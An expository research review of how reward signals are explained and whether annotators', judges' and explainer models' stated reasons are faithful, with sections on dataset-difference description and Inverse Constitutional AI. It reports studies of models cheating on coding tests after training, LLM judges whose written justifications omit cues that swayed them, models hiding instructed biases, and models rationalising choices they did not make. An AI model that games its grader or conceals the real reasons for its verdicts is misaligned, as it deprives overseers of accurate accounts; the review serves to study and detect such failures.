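# Can language-model explanations of what a reward signal rewards be trusted?

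## Reward signals and what an explanation of one claims

Companies train language models in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. It can then continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further to act as an assistant. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. The reward signal is whatever supplies the preferences or scores for that training.

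A reward signal consists of thousands of separate choices, or of a model with billions of parameters fitted to those choices, and neither comes with a written description of what it rewards. Researchers now use language models to infer what is rewarded and describe it in short, plain statements such as "prefers answers with headings" or "penalises refusals". A language model used this way is an explainer. Whether anyone should rely on such a statement depends partly on what it is about, and the same words can be about quite different things.

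### From choices to a trained model

The starting point is a preference dataset, a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the preferred one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in creating one: someone writes a prompt, language models usually generate the candidate responses, and an annotator, usually a person, picks one. The responses limit which preferences the labels can show. If both responses to every prompt are equally formal, the labels cannot show a preference about formality, however many people take part. The paper therefore separates the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express.

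The annotator can also be a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a widely used prompt for such an LLM judge. The prompt includes an instruction not to let the length of the responses influence the verdict, which is some evidence that length influences judges without that instruction.

Labels cover only the responses that an annotator has already compared, and training needs scores for new ones. Developers therefore fit a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

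P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score leaves each probability the same, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its internal numbers until the chosen responses tend to outscore the rejected ones. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31. The procedure does not use the annotator's reasons for the choice. Any feature that helps predict the labels lowers the penalty, including features that annotators never thought about.

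The last step trains the policy, the language model that will eventually talk to users. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal as

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from their starting values. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, as in direct preference optimisation. An explainer can then describe only the labels and the policy, because there is no separate score.

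### Annotators, reward model, policy

A reward model "prefers" headings if it gives higher scores to responses that have them. But "prefers headings" may also describe what annotators chose or what the policy learns to write, and it can be true of one of the three and false of another.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give the best direct evidence of a gap between people and reward models. They studied five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, vagueness) in four reward models trained on the same public data. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, and both the reward models and newly recruited people chose between the versions. Averaged over the five features, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the people's. The reward models and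 the people disagreed on 39.4% of comparisons, and on more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. "Prefers vague answers" is a fair description of these reward models but not of the people.

The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the annotators who produced the training labels, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two groups. However, the training data did contain preferences that the reward models could learn. When only one of two responses had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

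A statement that correctly describes annotators' choices may still be wrong about their values. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on the labels could still penalise mentions of sustainability where the subject is relevant.

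What a policy learns can also differ from what its reward model rewards. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, no matter how accurately it ranks them. If the variance of those scores falls a thousandfold, their lower bound on training time rises tenfold. The same reward model can therefore have very different effects on two policies. For example, if a policy always or never writes headings, a reward for using headings does not distinguish between its responses.

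A policy can also pick up habits that nobody rewarded. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) took coding answers written under a prompt that encouraged cheating on the tests, kept only the honest ones, and trained models on them without that prompt. GPT-4o cheated more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less. About half of the retained answers came with reasoning that discussed the test cases, and that reasoning probably passed on the habit. The experiment trained models to imitate 146 selected answers and used no reward model, so it bears on RLHF only by analogy.

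A change in a policy's behaviour also isn't enough to identify its cause. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, researchers at the company consider a model that has learned from documents that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact Python construction. If the model starts writing more of them, it may be writing for the grader, it may have inferred that users want them too, or the documents may just have made the construction more salient.

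### What a single statement asserts

Someone who explains a reward signal as "prefers lists" and expects others to act on it is making a claim about an attribute, a direction, a strength and a range of prompts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines the attribute as a description in words together with a test that decides whether any given text has it. "Contains a bulleted list" easily meets this definition, but "is well organised" doesn't meet it until someone specifies the test.

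They measure strength as the average difference in reward between versions of a response with and without the attribute, kept as alike as possible in other ways. The sign of that average gives the direction. Other researchers report strength as a change in the chance of winning. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 points with length held constant, and that refusing the request lowered it by 31. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert between the two scales. A reward gap of 0.1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%, an effect that may be real but too small to matter.

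Explainers most often leave out which prompts their claim applies to. Wang and colleagues tested formatting preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on a leading benchmark. On 512 varied prompts, it favoured bold type but none of the other six formatting features tested. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. The explanation "prefers lists" is therefore correct for how-to guides but unsupported in general.

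### Plausible, faithful, complete

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of a reward signal therefore identifies what actually affects the reward. Jacovi and Goldberg regarded an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who consults a system that predicts reoffending and takes its stated reasons to be the real ones.

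An invented case shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a reward model favours only headings, and we test it on 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, exactly one response has headings, and in 90 pairs that response is also the longer one, which is plausible because writers use headings to organise long answers. The reward model always picks the response with headings, so the explanation "prefers longer answers" correctly predicts 90 of the 100 choices. The explanation is still false, because adding two hundred words and no headings to a response does not change its score.

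Specialists would probably accept the false explanation without much thought, because a bias toward length is among the best-known faults of reward models. Checking it against past choices also offers little protection. The two explanations predict different choices only on the ten pairs in which the shorter response has the headings, and the labels on those pairs are noisy. Suppose annotators choose the response with headings 73% of the time, the rate for a reward gap of 1. On average, "prefers headings" then matches 73 labels in 100, and "prefers longer answers" matches between 68 and 69. In about one such dataset in ten, the false explanation matches at least as many labels as the true one.

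A developer who mistakenly believed that the reward model scores answers higher for being longer might subtract a small penalty for every word, and the policy could then keep its headings and trim the text between them. Without a penalty, training would make answers longer if the policy's answers with headings tended to run long, even though the reward model does not reward length itself.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Explanations of reward models are easier to test than most, because anyone with access to the model can edit responses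 thousands of times and see whether the score changes, which is harder to do with human annotators.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard, because any explanation simplifies. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs. For example, the explanation "prefers lists" could be limited to how-to guides and judged on those.

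A faithful explanation can still leave out most of what a reward signal rewards. If the invented reward model also marked down refusals, "prefers headings" would still be correct, but it would not prepare a reader for the policy learning to refuse less often. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of a music recommender, borrows two terms from logic for this distinction. Soundness is "nothing but the truth", and completeness is "the whole truth". A complete explanation of a reward signal includes every feature that materially affects the reward, and somebody has to decide what counts as material.

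Completeness is harder to establish because it concerns things that nobody has yet named. Wang and colleagues found that a reward signal favoured brief quotations attributed to officials in answers about made-up events. They then tested a broader attribute, invented detail of any kind. It raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, while a strong LLM judge favoured the invented version only 16% of the time. The narrow finding was correct, but a developer who fixed only the preference for quotations would have left the larger problem in place.

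### The decisions that rest on a description

A reward model can already predict which response will win, but a prediction alone gives developers nothing to object to. They want an explanation in words, such as "prefers invented detail", so that they can object to what is being rewarded before they pay to train a policy.

Cleaning the data is the least demanding use of an explanation, because a reliable correlation in the labels is enough. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters often favoured a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other scores held up. The researchers could not be sure that the features they found had caused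 the annotators' choices, but a reward model can learn from a correlation either way.

Repairing a reward model requires knowing not only which features it rewards but also whether it rewards them too much. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing response displayed the unwanted feature, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For list structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had already rewarded lists about as much as people preferred them, so the added pairs overcorrected.

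Approving a training run is the most demanding use of a reward description, because the approver has to predict how a policy that does not exist yet will behave. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a spreading habit of goblin metaphors to a reward applied only to one optional personality. A faithful description of that reward would have shown that it favoured goblin metaphors, but predicting that the habit would spread to users who had never selected the personality would have required further evidence about training.

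## Asking the annotator or the judge for its reasons

The easiest way to explain a preference is to ask whoever expressed it. Some preference datasets already include annotators' written reasons, and an LLM judge can generate a justification for its verdict with very little extra compute. But the stated reason may not be what actually determined the preference.

A stated reason may be a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification that someone composes to fit a choice without drawing on what produced it. Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers because of its length, then writes that it was more accurate. This explanation is a rationalisation if the annotator sincerely believes it, and a lie if the annotator knows that length decided the matter. If the annotator did choose the answer for its accuracy but overlooked a wrong date in it, the explanation contains a simple error about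 the answer but correctly reports why it was chosen. A rationalisation can consist entirely of true statements, since the longer answer may well be more accurate, so checking a reason against the two responses will not expose it.

### People who defend choices they did not make

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people cited differences between the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer a plausible cause from general beliefs about what affects such choices, so their reports are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Philosophers still argue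 over the case. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics about introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report on.

Later experiments swapped the choice itself. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first study of choice blindness, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces, received the photograph and explained their choice. On three of 15 trials, a card trick gave them the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that their reasons for swapped and genuine choices did not differ measurably in certainty or specificity, so a confident, detailed reason is no more trustworthy than a vague one.

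Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the experiment on preference annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, workers saw a page with one response, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify choosing it. On four of those ten pages, the response was actually the one they had rejected. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

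In 42 of the other 182 justifications, workers relied on content from the swapped response, which is clear confabulation. In 69, they described the response they had actually chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. The remaining 71 were too vague to match either response ("Good response. I like it"). Many of the choices were probably close calls, since the workers agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both in view, so the rate in ordinary annotation may be lower.

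Some annotators may have no settled preference to explain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

People can also describe their choices well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between options that differed on several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then report how they chose. Across five studies, accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, because the rent is an obvious reason to choose a home. Annotators' reasons are therefore probably better evidence about accuracy or relevance than about length or layout, which few people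 would give as reasons for calling an answer better. These reasons can still serve as a partial check on other methods. Movva and colleagues report a 60.4% match between features learned from preference data and annotators' explanations.

### Why a critique need not cause the verdict

LLM judges usually comment on the responses before giving a verdict. Under the prompt that Lambert reproduces, the judge writes a short comparison of the two responses and then gives its verdict in a fixed format. A generative reward model is a language model whose judgments serve as a reward signal, and developers can get a score from it as well as a choice. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the score for response A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "A" as its verdict.

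Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A critique can therefore influence the verdict that follows, and there is good evidence that it often does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that many judges became less consistent when told to answer without an explanation, although a few of the strongest stayed as consistent or improved slightly on hard comparisons. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning before the verdict raised judges' consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% in a test of bias towards wordy answers. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that, on up to 5.5% of pairs, some judges start with one verdict and then change to the other as they reason.

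But a critique can influence the verdict and still leave out the cause. Suppose a label in the prompt says that an expert wrote response A. The label makes the critique more likely to praise A, and the praise makes a verdict for A more likely. Yet the critique mentions only A's clarity, not the label. The label can also affect the verdict directly, because it remains in the prompt while the model writes. The verdict's probability doesn't help to find the cause either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons first has already committed to a verdict in its reasoning, and the verdict token only repeats it.

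Questioning a judge afterwards is even less reliable. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 had called a response unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had chosen that response, it explained that the response was stronger because it was focused and clear. Some models seem to catch the false claim only by rereading their own earlier reasons. When the first answer gave a choice but no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

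Asking for reasons may also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which models performed worse when asked for an explanation, and notes that both answers and explanations can vary between identical runs. If training uses a judge's verdicts without reasons, critiques requested later may describe a judge that decides somewhat differently.

### Whether judges mention the cue that moved them

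Researchers can test what a judge's critique omits by adding an irrelevant cue to the prompt, measuring how far it shifts the verdicts, and counting how often the judge mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any of its justifications.

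An honest judge would not need to mention the date every time, because most verdicts did not depend on it. But swapping the dates changed the winner in at least 30 of the 100 pairs, so the date must have made the difference in at least 30 of the 200 verdicts. A judge that cited the date only in those cases would have cited it in at least 15% of its justifications.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label. The table gives some of the results. "Shift" is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first response when the labels were swapped.

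| Judge | Label | Material | Shift | Justifications that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Stories | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Answers | −3 | 46% |

Judges usually did not mention factors such as the date or ethnicity in their justifications. Qwen3-235B, however, often mentioned the date when it judged answers and rarely when it judged stories, though the date affected its verdicts about equally in both. It also mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its justifications for answers, though ethnicity had almost no net effect on its choices. So whether a judge mentions a factor is weak evidence of whether that factor influenced it.

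Both experiments required the verdict before the reason, so the written reasons could not have influenced the choice. The results are therefore weaker evidence about judges that write a critique first. The models tested are also old, although newer judges are still easy to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests with cues such as position, length and claims of authority. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. These figures measure changes in verdicts, so they don't show whether newer judges report their reasons more accurately.

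*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint that swayed it. This is a fair point when the hint only adds to other considerations that the model reports, but the reasoning is still incomplete, and the missing factor may be the most important one. Counting how often models mention hints is also error-prone. On 100 cases that people had also labelled, one language model used to detect acknowledged hints was right 80% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 87% of the time.

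### Searching for factors that the reasoning omits

Planted labels can reveal only the omissions that researchers thought to test for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. They had seven models decide whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan, or admit a student to university. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, and each wrote out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") as it decided.

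For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications and proposed attributes that might affect the outcome. It then wrote two versions of many applications, one with a given attribute and one without, and the model under test decided on both. The method flags an attribute if two conditions hold. First, when the two decisions differ, they favour one version significantly more often than the other, after correcting for the number of attributes tested. Second, the model cites the attribute as a justification in its reasoning in no more than 30% of those cases. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application does not.

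One flagged attribute was religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model reasoned that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem in the version it rejected, and that creditworthiness outweighed them in the version it approved. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, and a reader would have to compare the two to see that something else decided the outcome.

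The search recovered gender and race effects that earlier researchers had found by hand. Every gender effect it flagged favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. It also found effects that nobody had listed in advance. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications in a formal tone. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast had few flagged attributes, partly because it discussed demographics openly. For one race-related attribute, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

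To check the method, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to apply biases and hide them. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 that the model was told to state openly. The method cannot find an attribute that the proposing model never suggests, and its edits sometimes change more than the intended attribute, a problem shared by reward-model tests that rewrite responses. More importantly for reward signals, the models were making yes-or-no decisions about applicants, not rewarding text. The results are good evidence that models' reasoning omits real influences, but they do not show which features a judge omits when it compares two responses.

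### When stated reasons do track the choice

Models can sometimes report what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025), researchers trained language models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between. The models could then report those weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for choices the researchers had not taught. An explanation of a reward signal needs this kind of report, although the attributes in these experiments were already explicit parts of the decision.

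*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A judge's reasons are therefore worth reading as a source of hypotheses, even though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

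### Training judges to give better reasons

Developers normally train a generative reward model to reach the right verdict, and this can make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split expert annotators' explanations into separate points and measured how many of them a judge's reasons covered. The best of 19 models covered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the annotators' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, the user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters. Both models chose the right response, but only o3 checked the lengths; o3-mini praised the emojis and accepted the statement in the response that it was within the limit.

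When the researchers trained a judge on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding both correct verdicts and agreement with the human reasons reduced that share to 0.05%. Rewarding only agreement with the reasons failed, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) also trains judges on how well their reasons agree with reference judgments. But human reasons can be rationalisations too, so a judge might learn to reproduce the annotators' explanations without learning why they chose as they did.

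In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score whether a critique supports its own verdict, without using human reasons. Part of the score is a worst-case sum over weighted criteria. For general prompts, the weights are 0.30 each for correctness and instruction-following, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. A critique that establishes only that the chosen response is more complete and clearer earns 0.40, then loses 0.60 because the other two criteria might favour the rival. Its total is −0.20, so it fails to support the verdict even if every statement in it is true. Other scores cover whether the claims are sound and whether the critique addresses the important differences. The researchers then trained judges to favour well-supported critiques, including over weaker ones that reached the same correct verdict.

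The share of reasons whose conclusions did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The researchers also changed an important fact in responses, and a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5% before training. Sun and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the reasons reflect the model's actual decision process. The edits test whether the critique depends on the response, but not whether the verdict depends on the critique. A judge could pass this test and still favour longer responses, as long as it wrote sound, relevant reasons for choosing them.

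## Having a language model describe how chosen and rejected responses differ

Annotators may not know why they chose a response, but their choices still leave a pattern in the data. If they favoured longer answers, the chosen responses will tend to be longer than the rejected ones, even if the annotators gave other reasons. An explainer model can read samples of both and propose differences, such as "gives more examples". Because it reads only a few samples at a time, many of its proposals will be wrong, so a second model checks each one on more text. This two-step procedure, called dataset-difference description, was in use before it was applied to preference data.

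### Comparing two piles of text

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built the procedure for any two groups of text. They showed GPT-3 five samples from each group and had it complete a sentence about how one group differed from the other. Repeating this with different samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. For each description, a question-answering model then judged which text fitted it better in 400 random pairs, with one text from each group. The system reported the five descriptions that separated the groups best.

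The researchers tested the method on 54 datasets where people had already described the difference. A smaller version of GPT-3, with no checking of its descriptions, came close to the human description on 7% of them. Adding checking raised this to 31%, training the explainer for the task raised it to 61%, and using a larger explainer raised it to 76%. The system's description was sometimes better than the human one. For example, several research groups had used one dataset to test whether models recognise subjective writing. The system described it as film reviews versus plot summaries, which is what the dataset's creators had built it from.

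A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a statement of what the user wanted to know and called the task D5. For a harder test, they generated 300 pairs of text collections that differed in a relevant way, such as topic, and also in a more conspicuous but irrelevant way, such as language. GPT-4 named the relevant difference in 27% of cases when it had both the user's goal and a checker. This fell to 8% without the checker and 15% without the goal. Current models would probably score far higher, but checking has remained important in later systems.

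The checking model also makes mistakes. For all five real-world findings that the D5 paper describes in detail, it estimated a larger difference than human raters did, and in four cases its estimate was at least twice as large. For example, it estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of Air Canada's budget subsidiary than in reviews of Air Canada itself, while human raters put the gap at 16 points. Some of the excess may arise because the model checked each proposal on the same half of the data used to generate it, while the human raters judged texts from the other half.

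### From piles to pairs

Two responses to the same prompt share a subject, so most of the differences between them could plausibly matter to the choice. The obvious way to use this method on a preference dataset is to group all the chosen responses together and all the rejected responses together, which loses that pairing. Ten responses drawn from the two groups may be about tax, football and soup, and those differences easily hide a mild preference for responses that include examples.

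Kostolansky (2024) encountered a related problem in a master's thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The thesis grouped similar preference pairs and had a language model write a principle for each group. The groups reflected conversation topics rather than preferences, and Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a separate paper with the same title, begin with single pairs instead. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model judges responses by it. Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI, starts with the judgments and looks for the principles. It seeks the list c that maximises

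agreement(original labels, labels that model M produces when it follows c)

with no more than n principles in c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. Without the limit n, a list could have a separate rule for every pair, which would recover all the labels and explain nothing.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Propose.** For each pair, the explainer sees both responses, learns which one the annotator selected, and suggests several rules of ten words or fewer, such as "Select the response that features a cat as the pet."
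2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together, and a standard algorithm sorts them into groups.
3. **Sample.** ICAI keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. **Vote.** A voter goes through the dataset and says which response each remaining rule favours, or that the rule does not apply. It does not see the annotator's label.
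5. **Filter.** ICAI drops rules that do not match more labels than they contradict, and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by labels matched minus labels contradicted, and keeps the top n.

This ranking can put a broad, weak rule above a narrow, accurate one. Findeis and colleagues tested rules on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with a varied group of annotators. A rule favouring overly lengthy responses applied to 97% of pairs and matched 58% of those labels. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 18% but matched 72%. Per 100 pairs, the length rule matches about 15 more labels than it contradicts and the list rule about 8 more, so the length rule ranks higher. A rule that applied to 8% of pairs and was always right would also have a margin of 8, but the filter would discard it for applying too rarely. A preference about how to handle dangerous requests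 could easily be that rare in a general dataset, and developers would particularly want to know about it.

The ranking also scores each rule separately, although the objective is to find the best list as a whole. Two rules that restate the same preference can both rank near the top, though an optional final round of clustering removes some of the repetition. ICAI therefore produces a reasonable list, but not necessarily the best one of its length.

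### Recovering rules that the researchers chose

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a real preference dataset, so Findeis and colleagues first made three artificial ones. Each has 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The labels in the "tastes" dataset favor cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry, because the researchers assumed that neither people nor models have strong preferences on these choices. The labels in the "good answers" dataset favor truthful, helpful and polite responses. The last dataset reverses the "good answers" labels, so the correct description is that the annotator prefers false, useless and rude responses.

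GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the principles and then labelled the same pairs by following them. The table shows how often its labels agreed with the original ones, averaged over six runs. For the last column, the principles were chosen at random instead of by voting and filtering.

| Dataset | No principles | ICAI's principles | Principles without voting or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes | 38% | 87% | 52% |
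| Good answers | 100% | 92% | 69% |
| Good answers, labels reversed | 0% | 84% | 31% |

The reversed dataset is the most informative because GPT-3.5 Turbo, on its own, disagreed with every label, so its own preferences cannot explain the 84%. Voting and filtering clearly also matter here, since the explainer's raw suggestions did worse than guessing on these labels.

A list of principles can match most of the labels and still be incomplete. The lowest-scoring list for the reversed labels matched 73% of them. Its five principles all concern low enthusiasm, vagueness or generic content, and none mentions falsehood, although preferring false answers was one of the three rules. The researchers suggest that a few principles against a model's normal preferences can make it adopt an opposite persona, which then reverses its judgment even on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, some of the agreement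 comes from the judge's persona rather than from the listed principles.

The pairs are also much simpler than real ones. All ten truthfulness pairs ask for the capital of the United States, and the false answer always argues for Paris. The highest-scoring list for the reversed labels accordingly includes a principle about getting the US capital wrong. That principle accurately describes those ten pairs, but it is much narrower than "prefers false answers".

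For the tastes dataset, the paper gives the rule as green over blue, yet the highest-scoring list has two principles that favour blue, and the median list has one. The best run matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would be very hard for a judge following those principles if ten of the labels favoured green. Most likely, the labels favoured blue and the paper states the rule backwards. The discrepancy can't be seen in the agreement figures, only by comparing the principles with the stated rules.

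In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) tested ICAI using 150 rejected responses from a public dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each one to follow one of five known principles, and the rewrite became the preferred response. ICAI generated principles from 100 of these pairs, and a judge using them recovered 92% of the labels on the other 50. Two modified versions of the algorithm reached 94% and 93%, but on 50 pairs the larger improvement is a single pair. A list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, recovered 62.5%, so the judge could guess some labels without any useful description.

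They also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how closely the recovered principles matched the five true ones. ICAI's list averaged 5.0, but even the true list, compared with itself, averaged only 5.8. A language model's rating is therefore an unreliable way to decide whether an explainer has found a known preference.

### What the explainer cannot see

Two responses differ in dozens of ways, and a single choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. Language models asked to explain the choice often give a rule that is far too specific. In one of Henneking and Beger's runs, one rule ICAI produced was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The later steps can discard such a rule but can't improve it, and the random draw in step 3 may keep it in place of a better one. Henneking and Beger's modified versions of ICAI prompt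 the model for more general rules and keep the rule nearest the centre of each group.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that ICAI often produces rules that apply to almost no pairs, or broad rules too vague to decide many of them. Their variant, ICAI+, tests candidate rules early, on a small sample, drops the worst, and has the explainer rewrite middling ones after seeing where they succeed and fail. The resulting rules applied to more pairs and were less repetitive, but accuracy in recovering human labels rose by only about one percentage point. They also found that different explainers wrote substantially different lists from the same data, so a single list is one of several possible accounts. Findeis and colleagues likewise warn that a principle can perform well even if the annotators didn't use it.

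Showing the explainer several pairs at once only partly helps. Suppose annotators pick the more detailed response 58% of the time. In a random sample of five pairs, the less detailed response would be preferred in most of the pairs about 35% of the time, and an explainer that described the sample accurately would then report the preference backwards. When Findeis and colleagues showed five pairs at a time, agreement rose from 92% to 98% on the good answers but fell from 84% to 69% on the reversed labels. The results varied so much between runs that neither change is reliable.

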